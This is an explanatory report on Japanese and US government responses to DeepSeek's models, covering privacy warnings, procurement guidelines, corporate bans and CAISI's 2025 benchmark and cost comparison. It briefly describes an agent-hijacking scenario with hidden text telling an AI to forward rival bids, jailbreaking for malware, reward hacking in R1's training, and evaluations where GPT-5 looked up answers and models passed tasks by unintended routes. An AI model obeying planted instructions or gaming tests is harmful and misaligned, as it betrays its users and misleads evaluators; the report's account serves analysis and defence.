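# How the United States and Japan Have Responded to Chinese Frontier AI Models Since DeepSeek

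## What did DeepSeek change, and who had to respond?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and within weeks governments in Asia, Europe and North America were restricting its use. Japan issued warnings about privacy and official procurement. The United States restricted use by officials, had a government testing centre evaluate Chinese models, and in 2026 ordered DeepSeek out of civilian agencies. Both countries had set up public bodies to study AI safety before R1 appeared. It is unclear whether those bodies are now becoming assessors of models from a rival country, the People's Republic of China (PRC).

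### The January 2025 release

DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. DeepSeek's prices were public. It charged $0.55 per million tokens (fragments of words) of new input, $0.14 for input its servers had already cached, and $2.19 for output. The trade publication Verdict compared the cached rate, DeepSeek's lowest, with $7.50 at OpenAI, more than fifty times as much.

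DeepSeek also let anyone download the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. It released them under the MIT licence, which lets users copy, modify and sell them, and it added six smaller models that need less computing power.

Investors worried most about how little the model cost to build. DeepSeek said in December 2024 that it had trained V3, the model R1 is built on, with just under $6 million worth of computing power, far less than American developers spend (Lim, 2025, *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*, Fortune). That figure excludes the further training that turned V3 into R1, but technology and semiconductor shares still fell sharply. Washington also worried that a Chinese company was close behind the American leaders, even though the US had restricted sales of advanced chips to China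 since 2022 in the hope of slowing Chinese AI.

Ordinary users moved faster than either group. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store, according to Radio Free Asia's *DeepSeek dilemma*. So officials could have it on their phones before their agencies had rules about it. The rules followed quickly. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a nationwide block, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea barred the service from government systems or devices, and the US Navy and NASA told their staff not to use it. Most of these measures were based on concern about what data the service collected and who in China might read it.

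### Two ways to use the same model

That concern applies fully to one way of using R1 and hardly at all to the other.

In a hosted service, the developer runs the model on its own machines, so whatever the user types into the app, website or programming interface is sent to the developer. In its privacy policy of May 2024, DeepSeek (2024) told users that it collected their input, IP address and device identifiers, stored the information in China, and might share it with law enforcement and public authorities where it believed in good faith that this was necessary. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *DeepSeek* (2025), read the terms in force at the release as giving the company broad rights over user data, including the right to train on it. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, says the December 2024 policy does not state where the data is stored. This appears to conflict with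 a January 2025 report by the technology site BGR, which quoted the policy's clause on storage in China.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on computers they choose. Running it this way sends no data to DeepSeek. American government testers did this in 2026 when they evaluated a later model, DeepSeek V4, on cloud-based Nvidia processors, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

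The download does include the model's trained behaviour, as R1's training shows. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning. The model produced 16 attempts at each question, a program checked the final answers, and training made the better attempts more likely. Accuracy on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1 itself, the company added further stages, including one meant to make the model helpful and harmless. To score harmlessness, it trained a second model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used these preference scores only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model began to get higher scores without giving better answers. The resulting caution, strong or weak, is stored in the same file of numbers as the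 mathematical skill, so anyone who downloads the file gets both and can retrain either.

A civil servant in Tokyo who pastes a forty-page file on a public tender into the DeepSeek app on her phone to get a summary sends the text to servers in China, along with her account details and device identifiers. Her ministry cannot take the text back, and it cannot check who reads it or whether DeepSeek trains on it. Chinese national security law can compel the company to disclose it. Carelessness could also expose it. Christakis notes that in January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with over a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys.

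If the ministry's IT department instead downloads R1 and installs it on a server in the building, the civil servant can paste in the same file without the text leaving the ministry. The company in Hangzhou never learns that she asked. For a ministry that worries only about confidentiality, this solves most of the problem.

But the model is still R1, and its own weaknesses remain. Suppose one bidder has hidden a line of white text in its tender documents, instructing any AI system that reads them to forward the rival bids. If the ministry has connected the model to its email, a poorly defended model may comply. This is called agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in material that an AI agent reads make it act against its user. An employee might also jailbreak the model by wording a request so that it gives help it would otherwise refuse, such as writing malware. And if the civil servant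 asks about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, the model may present Beijing's position as fact. In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot answered that the islands had "always been an inherent part of Chinese territory", Radio Free Asia reported.

All three problems can also arise in the app. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that American testers looked for them in 2025 on weights they ran themselves. Their results therefore apply directly to the ministry's server, but less exactly to the app, where DeepSeek can add filters or swap the model without notice.

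Running R1 on one's own server also carries a security risk. Christakis reports that the security firm Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, but found altered versions that can run arbitrary code as soon as a user loads them. A search of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned over 1,000 derivatives of R1. Even the official version required a setting that lets outside code run on the user's machine. An IT department that downloads one of the unsafe copies could suffer a worse leak than the app would have caused.

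Government measures also address either the app or the weights. Privacy warnings and app blocks deal with the flow of data but don't affect models that people run on their own servers. Tests of the weights measure how the model behaves, not what the app collects. Weights are also much harder to police. Downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 when NIST first published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that September. In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

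### The agencies

In the United States, the testing fell to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reformed it in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The DeepSeek evaluations came out under the name CAISI, so the older abbreviation remains the more useful one.

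Japan spread the work over several bodies. Its AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) opened on 14 February 2024 within the government-affiliated Information-technology Promotion Agency to examine methods for evaluating AI safety, according to *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a notice from the economy ministry (METI). The institute has no power to forbid anything. Kenji Hiramoto (2024) pointed out that it is not a regulator in *AI規制について* ("On AI regulation"), a talk he gave as its deputy director.

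The Personal Information Protection Commission oversees Japan's privacy law, and the Digital Agency leads the digitisation of government. Both had dealt with generative AI before R1's release. According to a summary from Japan's Cabinet Office (2024), by March 2024 the commission had cautioned the public about generative AI services, and the Digital Agency had handled an agreement among ministries on using such tools at work.

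At the time, the National Center of Incident Readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity (NISC), a unit of Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, was responsible for cybersecurity. The government has since reorganised it into the National Cybersecurity Office, which opened on 1 July 2025 (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Opening Ceremony of the National Cybersecurity Office*, 2025). According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the plan was for a single body to coordinate all cybersecurity policy as a matter of national security. Japanese documents therefore refer to NISC in the first months after R1 and to the National Cybersecurity Office later.

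### How to recognise repurposing

Repurposing here means a change in a safety body's main task, from reducing the risks of AI in general to assessing rival countries' models for national security. Testing a Chinese model does not by itself show repurposing, because a body concerned with AI risk in general has good reason to test whatever models people use, and many people use DeepSeek. Five signs help distinguish a repurposed body from one still focused on general risk: its mandate, which models it tests, what qualities it measures, who uses its results, and whether it is free to publish unwelcome findings.

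The mandate is the easiest to check, because governments write it down. CAISI's current mandate, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes evaluating "U.S. and adversary" systems, alongside voluntary standards and joint research with industry. A mandate alone is weak evidence, because a minister can quickly rewrite it while the staff carry on as before, and the work can also change gradually without any rewrite.

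The choice of models is better evidence of daily practice. A general safety body would choose models for their ability or reach, whoever made them. If CAISI publishes assessments only of PRC models, and includes American models only for comparison, that suggests it has been repurposed. But CAISI also has voluntary agreements with American developers to test their systems, and a developer may prefer to keep the results private. The published record could therefore make the centre look more focused on China than it is.

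Resistance to hijacking matters in a model from any country, while price and market share have more to do with commercial rivalry. CAISI's CCP alignment score measures the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with, so it can detect only one government's influence. Measuring this is reasonable because users may take propaganda for fact, but a body worried about propaganda in general would want similar scores for other governments.

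Developers can use test results to repair flaws, purchasing officers to decide against buying, and security officials to build a case against a foreign supplier. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement to support AI evaluation in purchasing by the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials closer to the president's advisers. In Japan, the National Security Secretariat and the Defence Ministry were already among the bodies behind Japan AISI at its founding, according to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024). Their involvement today is therefore not evidence of change, though a new instruction from them to test Chinese models would be.

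Freedom to publish is the hardest to observe, because a report that officials suppress leaves no public trace. The best available evidence is whether a body has ever published findings its own government would not welcome, for instance that a PRC model matches an American one, or that an American model fails a safety test. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its silence could reflect political pressure or a small office in disarray. The same doubt applies to Japan AISI, which by its own account of its first year works to instructions from the Cabinet Office and the ministries.

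## What did Japan warn about, and what did it restrict?

In February 2025, Japanese authorities warned the public about where DeepSeek stores user data and told ministries to seek advice before using the service, but they did not ban it. The government-wide rules in force since September 2026 do not ban DeepSeek or any other PRC model either. The strictest limit in those rules is that officials may not, in principle, enter confidential information into a public chatbot. That limit dates from 2023 and applies equally to ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

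### The first week of February 2025

Japanese politicians first objected to what DeepSeek's chatbot said about territory. On 31 January 2025, Itsunori Onodera, policy chief of the governing Liberal Democratic Party, complained in the House of Representatives that the chatbot described the Senkaku Islands as Chinese. He called the app dangerous and wanted downloads to stop, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning*. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba agreed and said there was a need to develop and use trustworthy AI.

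Digital Minister Masaaki Taira raised privacy concerns the next day at a lecture in Nago, Okinawa. He said officials should refrain from using DeepSeek until the doubts about data protection were resolved, or be cautious if they had to use it. He left the protection of ordinary users to the Personal Information Protection Commission, and planned to alert the ministries through the cybersecurity centre, NISC. The newspaper summarised this as a request that officials refrain from using DeepSeek, but Taira's advice was not binding and allowed cautious use when necessary.

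The commission published its notice, "Information on DeepSeek", on 3 February. It addressed users of the service and covered only DeepSeek. The commission said it singled out the company because DeepSeek's privacy policy, unlike those of other services in Japan, existed only in Chinese and English. The commission therefore set out two points from the policy, which Hiroshima University's *Notice Concerning Generated AI such as DeepSeek, etc* gives in English. DeepSeek stores the data it acquires, including personal information, on servers in the PRC, and Chinese law applies to that data. The relevant laws cover personal data, data security, cybersecurity and intelligence, according to MLex's *Japan users warned of DeepSeek's data practices by Japanese privacy regulator* (2025).

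The notice was informational and required nothing of users or DeepSeek. It covered only the hosted service, not copies of R1 that people run themselves. The grounds for the warning remained for app users a year later, because DeepSeek's February 2026 privacy policy still named a company registered in China as the controller of their data.

The notice to ministries followed on 6 February. It was an "office communication", an informal official letter, from the secretariat of the executive committee of the Digital Society Promotion Council, a cross-ministry body on digital policy. The blog post *Japanese government agencies warned about generative AI developed by China's Deepseek* (2025) reproduces and translates a report on it by the broadcaster NHK. The secretariat asked government agencies and similar bodies to recognise the risks of using the service and to consult NISC and the Digital Agency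 before deciding whether to use it. Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshimasa Hayashi said the government had put its policy in writing to make sure agencies followed it thoroughly.

Agencies therefore had to ask before using DeepSeek, but they still made the decision themselves. The letter's title refers to "DeepSeek and other" generative AI, so the secretariat did not need to write a new letter whenever another Chinese company released a chatbot.

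### What ministries had already agreed

Japanese officials were already working under limits that ministries had adopted for ChatGPT on 8 May 2023, so the letter of 6 February looks mild only when read alone. The council's executive committee set out these limits in *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第2.1版）* (2025) ("Agreement on the use of ChatGPT and other generative AI at work"), a March 2025 update that mainly changed which body ministries report to.

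The agreement's restrictions depend on how a ministry obtains the service. If anyone can use a cloud service by accepting its standard terms, a ministry is one of millions of customers and usually cannot ask for special treatment on security or data handling. Officials are therefore not allowed to enter confidential information into it. The committee put the ChatGPT of the time in this category, and DeepSeek's public app also fits the definition.

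Officials can use the service for other information, but they need approval. Their ministry must first decide which kinds of work are suitable. An official then applies, stating the purpose and who will use the service, and a designated manager approves or refuses. The ministry tracks the use afterwards. The committee also warned against "shadow IT", cloud services that staff use without permission, because nobody can tell who is using what and leaks become more likely.

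A ministry that negotiates its own contract is allowed to do more. Under the 2025 version, it could handle some moderately confidential information if it analysed the risks, logged prompts and answers, limited the first users to groups such as officials, and got the consent of a cross-ministry AI committee.

These rules would have applied to the civil servant in Tokyo with her forty-page tender file. If the file contained unopened bids or anything else confidential, she could not have pasted it into DeepSeek or ChatGPT even in January 2025, before anyone in government had issued a warning. If it contained only the published tender notice, she needed her ministry's approval. From 6 February, the ministry was also expected to consult NISC and the Digital Agency before approving DeepSeek.

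An administrative body may also breach privacy law if it enters personal information it holds into an AI system and the provider uses that information for anything other than producing the answer. The Digital Agency warned of this in *〇〇省 生成AIシステム利活用ルール（ひな形 Ver1.0）* (2025), a template for each ministry's staff rules, and told officials to check that the provider would not train on such data. DeepSeek's terms allowed such training, so an official who typed a citizen's details into the app risked breaking Japanese law regardless of the February notices.

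The other older rule covers only IT purchases. In December 2018 ministries agreed to consult the cybersecurity centre about supply-chain risk, the danger that a supplier builds in or leaves open a way to attack the buyer, before buying sensitive IT. DeepSeek's app was free, so officials could start using it without triggering this procedure. The secretariat therefore had to write to agencies, asking them to apply the spirit of the agreement even when they bought nothing.

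### From a letter to a standing rule

On 27 May 2025, the government wrote the content of the informal letter into a new guideline on buying and using generative AI. In the copy that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published, agencies are to recognise the risks of a service, seek NISC's advice and then decide appropriately. The executive committee adopted a revised edition on 12 June 2026, and most of it took effect on 1 September. The Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026) ("Guideline on buying and using generative AI for the evolution and innovation of government") keeps this instruction but replaces NISC with the National Cybersecurity Office.

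Ministries must follow this type of guideline, so the consultation carries more weight than it did in February 2025. But a ministry may still choose DeepSeek after hearing the office's advice, and the guideline sets no criteria for that advice.

The passage also doesn't single out any country. The only risk it spells out is that a service with servers outside Japan falls under local law, so a foreign government might censor or seize the data. That applies to servers in the United States as well as in China. The passage begins with the use of generative AI in general and names DeepSeek only in the title of the February letter. Read literally, it would have ministries consult the cybersecurity office about American chatbots too, but it is unclear whether they read it that way.

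The purchasing rules also make no distinction by country, as none of the 33 requirements in the guideline's checklist for suppliers of generative AI systems concerns where the developer is based. Suppliers must be able to state which model and version they use, restrict output that could help with terrorism or crime, and protect the whole system against manipulation. A ministry may award extra points for a system suited to Japan's language and culture. If a contractor offered a system built on R1, the ministry would learn which model it was getting, but the checklist would not disqualify the bid for using R1.

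The developer's country also doesn't affect whether a project counts as high-risk. High-risk projects go before an advisory board of experts and officials. The 2025 edition used four questions to decide this: how much harm an error could do, who will use the system, whether a person checks the output, and whether the system would store or learn from confidential or personal information. The 2026 edition dropped the last question. The confidentiality rules still apply, but sensitive data no longer raises a project's score on this test.

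Onodera's complaint about the Senkaku Islands may be reflected in both editions. Among the risks for ministries to consider, they list AI output that takes too little account of language, culture or history and leads an official to publish something contrary to the national interest. They also list output that departs from political neutrality. A model that calls the Senkakus Chinese fits the first risk, but so would an American model that got Japanese history wrong. Officials must use their own judgement, checking the facts and correcting problematic wording before they use an answer.

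The 2026 edition also covers agent hijacking, which it calls indirect prompt injection. It recommends several layers of defence: training the model to resist improper instructions, screening the outside material it reads, checking its output, and limiting the system's permissions. These would help against the hidden white text in a bidder's documents. For full AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, the guideline requires oversight and incident reporting but sets few specific measures.

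For Chinese open-weight models, one footnote matters more than the passage on DeepSeek. For cloud services that handle confidential information, ministries choose in principle from a list kept under ISMAP, the government's security assessment scheme. A cloud company can register the platform on which it offers AI models without registering each model, and the government will then normally treat the data in those AI services as secure. So if a registered company offered R1 on its platform, the service could meet the ISMAP standard even though nobody had assessed R1. That makes sense for confidentiality, because the data would stay with the cloud company. But a ministry can't use the list to judge how a model behaves, so it has to rely on the checklist and its own testing.

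### Defence, ministries and local government

The guideline excludes government systems that handle designated state secrets, important economic security information, documents classified as secret, or sensitive information on national security or public order. These exclusions cover much of the work of the Defence Ministry and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military. Other security rules govern such systems, so the lack of a ban in the guideline is not evidence that the armed forces may use DeepSeek for sensitive work.

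The guideline still leaves real power to the individual ministries it covers. Each appoints a chief AI officer, who writes the ministry's rules for staff and reports on its AI systems to the advisory board about once a quarter. The template for those rules refers staff to the DeepSeek letter and repeats the warning about foreign servers. The government-wide rule is a minimum, so a ministry could refuse DeepSeek altogether under its own security policy, or achieve the same result by approving no applications.

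Local governments have more freedom still. They are only invited to refer to the guideline where necessary, whereas independent administrative agencies, public bodies that carry out work for the ministries, are expected to act in line with it. The government took a similar approach in May 2023, when ministries adopted the ChatGPT agreement. The interior ministry sent the agreement to prefectures and large cities the same day and asked them to pass it on to smaller municipalities. Its covering letter, *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用について* (2023) ("On the use of ChatGPT and other generative AI at work"), described this as "technical advice" under the Local Autonomy Act. Cities do not have to follow such advice, but they must comply with the privacy law.

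Universities also passed on the warnings. Hiroshima University's computer security team circulated both February notices. On 28 February 2025 the University of Tsukuba gave its students broader advice. It said that it can be unclear how a service from any country handles information, so students should enter personal details and unpublished research only into platforms they trust.

### Company bans

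Some large companies went further than the government. Toyota banned DeepSeek over information security, and SoftBank restricted access to it and barred employees from downloading the app onto work devices. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries refused employees' requests to use it. Kyodo News reported these decisions on 12 February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Toyota and SoftBank Block DeepSeek as Japanese Companies Ban the AI Model*.

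These were the companies' own choices, since the February notices did not require them. The government's warning may have encouraged them, but the firms that explained their decisions to Kyodo cited ordinary business risks. A large housing company feared leaks and the use of its data for training. An executive at a materials company contrasted DeepSeek with the Microsoft product its staff already used and judged DeepSeek risky.

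The bans are weaker evidence about DeepSeek than they appear, for two reasons. Kyodo found that many Japanese companies permit a few American AI services and block all others. A new chatbot from any country would therefore often start out banned. SoftBank also had a commercial reason to prefer a competitor, OpenAI. On 3 February its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, appeared with OpenAI's Sam Altman to announce a joint venture, SB OpenAI Japan. SoftBank planned to put $3 billion a year into it, as Chiang and Wang report in *SoftBank suspends DeepSeek usage amid OpenAI collaboration*. SoftBank's security concerns may still have been sincere, but its decision is hard to read as a neutral judgment of DeepSeek.

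### Was advice enough?

Japan's commission published two facts about DeepSeek's privacy policy, but neighbours with similar concerns acted more forcefully. In *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs advised government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to restrict DeepSeek products. The Asia Business Daily reported the measure as a ban on all ministries. South Korea's privacy regulator announced a suspension of the DeepSeek app in the country from 15 February 2025 until it complied with Korean privacy law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'DeepSeek App Domestic Service' Temporarily Suspended*.

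The case for Japan's approach within government is fairly good. The 2023 agreement already kept confidential information out of every public chatbot, so a ban on DeepSeek would have added protection only for non-confidential material, such as a published white paper that an official wanted to summarise. That would have had some value, because even harmless questions can reveal what a ministry is working on, but it would have been a small gain compared with the older rule. A general procedure also adapts better than a list of banned services. It covers the next Chinese service without a new decision, and it lets a ministry treat the app differently from a copy of the model on its own server, which a simple ban on "DeepSeek" might not allow.

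The government also wants officials to use more AI, which a ban would not have helped achieve. The guideline presents wider use and risk management as parts of the same task, and Japan's 2025 AI law also promotes the technology. Blocking a model by nationality would not have conflicted with that aim, but it would have required a judgement about one country, which the Japanese texts avoid.

The main weakness is that consultation works only if someone asks. An official who ignores the approval rule and opens the app on her own phone is unlikely to consult the cybersecurity office first. The executive committee recognised this danger in its warning about shadow IT. SoftBank addressed it on work devices by blocking downloads, while the government's letter relied on staff to obey. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how strict the system is, because the guideline does not require anyone to publish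 the advice or the resulting decisions. The system is effectively a ban if the cybersecurity office always advises against DeepSeek and ministries always follow that advice, but it restricts very little if ministries seldom ask.

The criticism is stronger where the public is concerned. Onodera wanted people to stop downloading the app, and the commission's notice did nothing to stop them. The notice gave users information in Japanese that DeepSeek's own policy did not offer in that language, which helps those who see the notice and care where their data goes. It did not require DeepSeek to publish the policy in Japanese, store data elsewhere or stop using conversations for training.

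It is less certain that a suspension would have achieved much more. *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a study of regulators' responses, reports that the service was constrained in the West but grew by 960% worldwide, and stresses how hard it is to enforce national rules against a company abroad. Supporters of advice can cite the growth, while supporters of bans can cite the constraint in the West. The worldwide figure doesn't show what a suspension would have done in Japan, because it includes many countries that never tried to restrict DeepSeek. Suspending the app also would not have affected the downloaded weights.

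## How capable and how cheap did CAISI find DeepSeek in 2025?

On 30 September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's best model nearly matched the leading American models on knowledge questions but fell well behind them at hacking and repairing software. It also found that the model cost more to use than an American model of similar ability. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* called the report the first comprehensive assessment by a government agency of DeepSeek against American frontier models. The large capability gap appears in public tests that others can repeat. The cost finding is much narrower because it rests on a comparison with one American model at the prices of the time.

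### What CAISI tested

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, which was released that August. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. V3.1 is the fairest match for GPT-5 because the two came out two weeks apart. R1 was eight months old when CAISI published the results, so its scores mainly show how fast DeepSeek was improving.

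CAISI tested the models on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a set way. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six covered areas such as censorship and resistance to attack. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with academic institutions and federal agencies, according to NIST.

TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using the developers' own services. That can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the other three models. CAISI therefore did not test DeepSeek's app or its paid API.

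Speed is harder to attribute to the model than accuracy is. TechRepublic gives an average response time of 1.7 seconds for DeepSeek, compared with 1.2 seconds for leading American models, and says DeepSeek could handle only 64,000 tokens of text at once. Both figures depend partly on hardware and settings, so a buyer with different hardware could get faster responses and a higher token limit from the same weights. *QSTRBench* (2026), a paper that tests language models on reasoning about space and time, lists V3.1 with a limit of 163,840 tokens.

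### Scores by field

In December 2025, CAISI reprinted its scores on eight of the performance benchmarks when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
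| Knowledge | MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| Science | GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| Hacking | CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
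| Hacking | Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |

The knowledge and science tests consist of exam questions, and those in MMMLU are in many languages. V3.1 came within about one point of the best American model on MMLU-Pro and slightly beat Opus 4 on GPQA. It also beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* describes the American lead in mathematics as slight. That description fits SMT 2025 better than OTIS-AIME 2025, where GPT-5 finished 14 points ahead of V3.1.

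The leading models already answer most of the questions on such tests correctly, so similar scores can hide a difference that matters in use. On GPQA, GPT-5 got 13.1% of the answers wrong and V3.1 got 20.7% wrong, which is over 50% more errors. A firm that has to check thousands of answers would notice the difference, though someone who asks an occasional science question hardly would.

In the software and hacking tests, the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model must fix real past bugs in open-source programs, V3.1 trailed the best American model by 12 points. It trailed by 34 points on Cybench, where the model must break into a system or search through files to find a secret string, and by 30 points on CVE-Bench, where it must write a working attack on a known vulnerability.

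DeepSeek had improved most at this kind of work. Between R1 in January and V3.1 in August, its scores on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench both more than doubled, while its MMLU-Pro score rose by only 1.5 points. R1 could already answer most of the exam questions, but it was much worse at completing long tasks without making mistakes.

### What "over 20% more tasks" means

NIST announced that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cyber. The scores show that this percentage is relative to the number of tasks DeepSeek's model solved, not a difference in percentage points.

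On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing faulty programs, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%.

The same division gives 82% more tasks on CVE-Bench and 84% more on Cybench. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* accordingly reports a range of 20% to 80%. The announcement used the bottom of that range, which is accurate but gives little idea of how far behind DeepSeek was at hacking.

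The software figure also depends on choosing the best American model separately for each test, whereas a customer may use one model for everything. GPT-5 had the highest score on five of the eight benchmarks, but on SWE-bench Verified it solved only 15% more tasks than V3.1.

### How far the capability gap holds

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks. Hartford develops open models without the usual refusals and has a stake in how governments treat open weights, but the point is correct. Still, keeping the tests private prevents developers from training models on the questions. The objection also doesn't affect most of the finding, because V3.1 trails on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, which are both public.

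Hartford's complaint about the choice of rivals is stronger. The evaluation left out Llama and Mistral, two well-known families of open models, so it cannot show how DeepSeek compares with open models in general. It did include gpt-oss, an open American model. V3.1 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks, including by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, and trailed it only in hacking. But gpt-oss is much smaller than V3.1. *QSTRBench* lists the larger version of gpt-oss at 117 billion parameters and V3.1 at 685 billion.

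Anyone who needs to run a model on their own server has fewer options. A ministry in Tokyo that wants to keep its tender files on its premises, for example, cannot install GPT-5 or Opus 4. Of the models CAISI tested, it could choose only between DeepSeek's and gpt-oss, and V3.1 was more capable than gpt-oss on most of the tasks in the table. The fact that DeepSeek lags behind the leading models is therefore a poor guide to choosing an open-weight model.

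The hacking scores are less precise than their decimal places suggest. In a later review of its test logs, CAISI described a private version of CVE-Bench with 15 tasks, so each task is worth almost seven points and a 30-point gap is four or five tasks. The review also found that several models, including Opus 4, had passed some of these tasks without exploiting the intended vulnerability. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 looking up the answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528.

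Those logs may not be the ones behind the September scores. Even if they were, and GPT-5 lost credit for one of Cybench's 40 tasks per instance, its score would fall by 7.5 points and it would still lead V3.1 by 26 points.

Token budgets, which limit how much text an agent can process before it has to stop, are another source of doubt. CAISI acknowledged in 2026 that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its budgets, its instructions and the software it puts around the model. According to Daily Security Review, the 2025 report gave similar reasons for the gap between developers' own scores and independent ones. The same budget can affect models differently, because one that writes at length before it acts will run out sooner. The 54.8% is V3.1's score under CAISI's conditions, and a larger budget could narrow or widen the gap between models.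 CAISI called the findings preliminary and limited to the fields it had tested.

### How the cheaper model came out dearer

R1 had become known partly for costing a small fraction of what OpenAI charged. But CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks.

CAISI set out its method in May 2026, when it evaluated DeepSeek V4. Accounts of the 2025 comparison agree with it in outline, though some details may have changed in between. The method has four steps:

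1. CAISI chooses an American model for comparison. It drops those that perform significantly worse than the DeepSeek model on public benchmarks and those that charge significantly more per token. In 2025 it settled on GPT-5-mini.
2. Both models attempt the same tasks, and CAISI keeps the tasks that both solve.
3. For each of these tasks, CAISI counts the tokens that go in and come out, and multiplies them by the developer's published prices. Input that the servers have already cached has its own, lower price.
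4. CAISI averages the cost per task on each benchmark and compares the two models.

The result is the cost of a finished task, which can differ greatly from the price per token. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025), a study from outside government, compares GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on the same 40 code changes. GPT-5 costs five times as much per token, but its token bill was seven times as high ($7.75 against $1.09) because it also used more tokens. With fees for web searches included, the totals were $19.54 and $10.21, so GPT-5 cost less than twice as much overall.

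DeepSeek V3.1's published prices were lower than GPT-5's, but not clearly lower than those of GPT-5-mini, the model CAISI chose for comparison. *QSTRBench* lists V3.1 at $0.56 per million tokens of input and $1.68 per million of output. GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10, while GPT-5-mini cost $0.25 and $2.00. V3.1 was therefore more than twice as expensive as GPT-5-mini on input and only 16% cheaper on output. TechRepublic described DeepSeek as cheaper on paper but not in real use, but the published prices clearly support "cheaper on paper" only in the comparison with GPT-5.

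Suppose both models repair the same faulty program, each using 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. An agent uses far more input than output because each step feeds the conversation so far back into the model. These token counts are invented, and the calculation ignores the discount for cached input.

| | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.1 | 11.2 cents | 1.7 cents | 12.9 cents |
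| GPT-5-mini | 5.0 cents | 2.0 cents | 7.0 cents |

GPT-5-mini is 46% cheaper here, although both models used the same number of tokens. If each model instead received a 500-token mathematics problem and wrote 10,000 tokens of working, V3.1 would be cheaper, at 1.7 cents compared with 2.0 cents for GPT-5-mini. When both models use the same number of tokens, they cost about the same on tasks with equal input and output, and GPT-5-mini is cheaper on tasks with more input than output.

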